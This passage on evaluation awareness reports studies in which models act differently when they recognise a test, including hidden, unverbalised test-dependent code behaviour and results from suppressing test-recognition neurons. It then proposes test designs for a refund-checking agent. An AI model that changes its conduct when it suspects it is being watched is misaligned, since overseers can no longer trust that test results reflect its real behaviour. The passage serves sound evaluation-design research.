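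Other experiments show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. The kind of test a model thinks it is taking also matters. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety. A refund agent that suspects its vigilance is being tested might therefore check more carefully than it would in ordinary use.

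Searching the agent's reasoning for remarks about testing is not a sufficient safeguard. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of all six models it studied, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no sign of recognising a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code differently in tests and in normal use. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, a difference of 7 points remained in one model and 65 points in a smaller one.

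Researchers can also suppress a model's internal activity linked to recognising tests, but the results are hard to interpret. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, did this in one model and found that it also refused fewer requests. The loss of explicit remarks about testing explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop arose because the suppressed neurons also contribute directly to refusal, so the intervention had changed more than the model's recognition of the test.

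This problem could be worse for a test of verification. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressed features linked to "fake or suspicious content". The model then said less about being tested and misbehaved more. But a refund agent needs to be alert to fake and suspicious content to do its job. If the agent checked fewer photos after such features were suppressed, the tester could not tell whether it had stopped suspecting a test or the customer.

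A more practical approach is to make the test resemble the job. The tester can mix real claims whose truth the shop later established into the agent's ordinary work, using the same tools and message formats, and compare how often the agent looks up these claims with how often it looks up live ones. The tester can also tell the agent in a random half of cases that it is being tested. If it looks up 80% of claims with the notice and 50% without, its checking depends on whether it expects a test. Equal rates would be less informative, because the agent may have recognised the test in both halves.

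A realistic test needs more claims. The crossed design works best when the courier refutes half of the claims, but an agent that normally sees 5% false claims might notice the higher rate. At 5%, a tester would need 2,000 claims to include 100 false ones.
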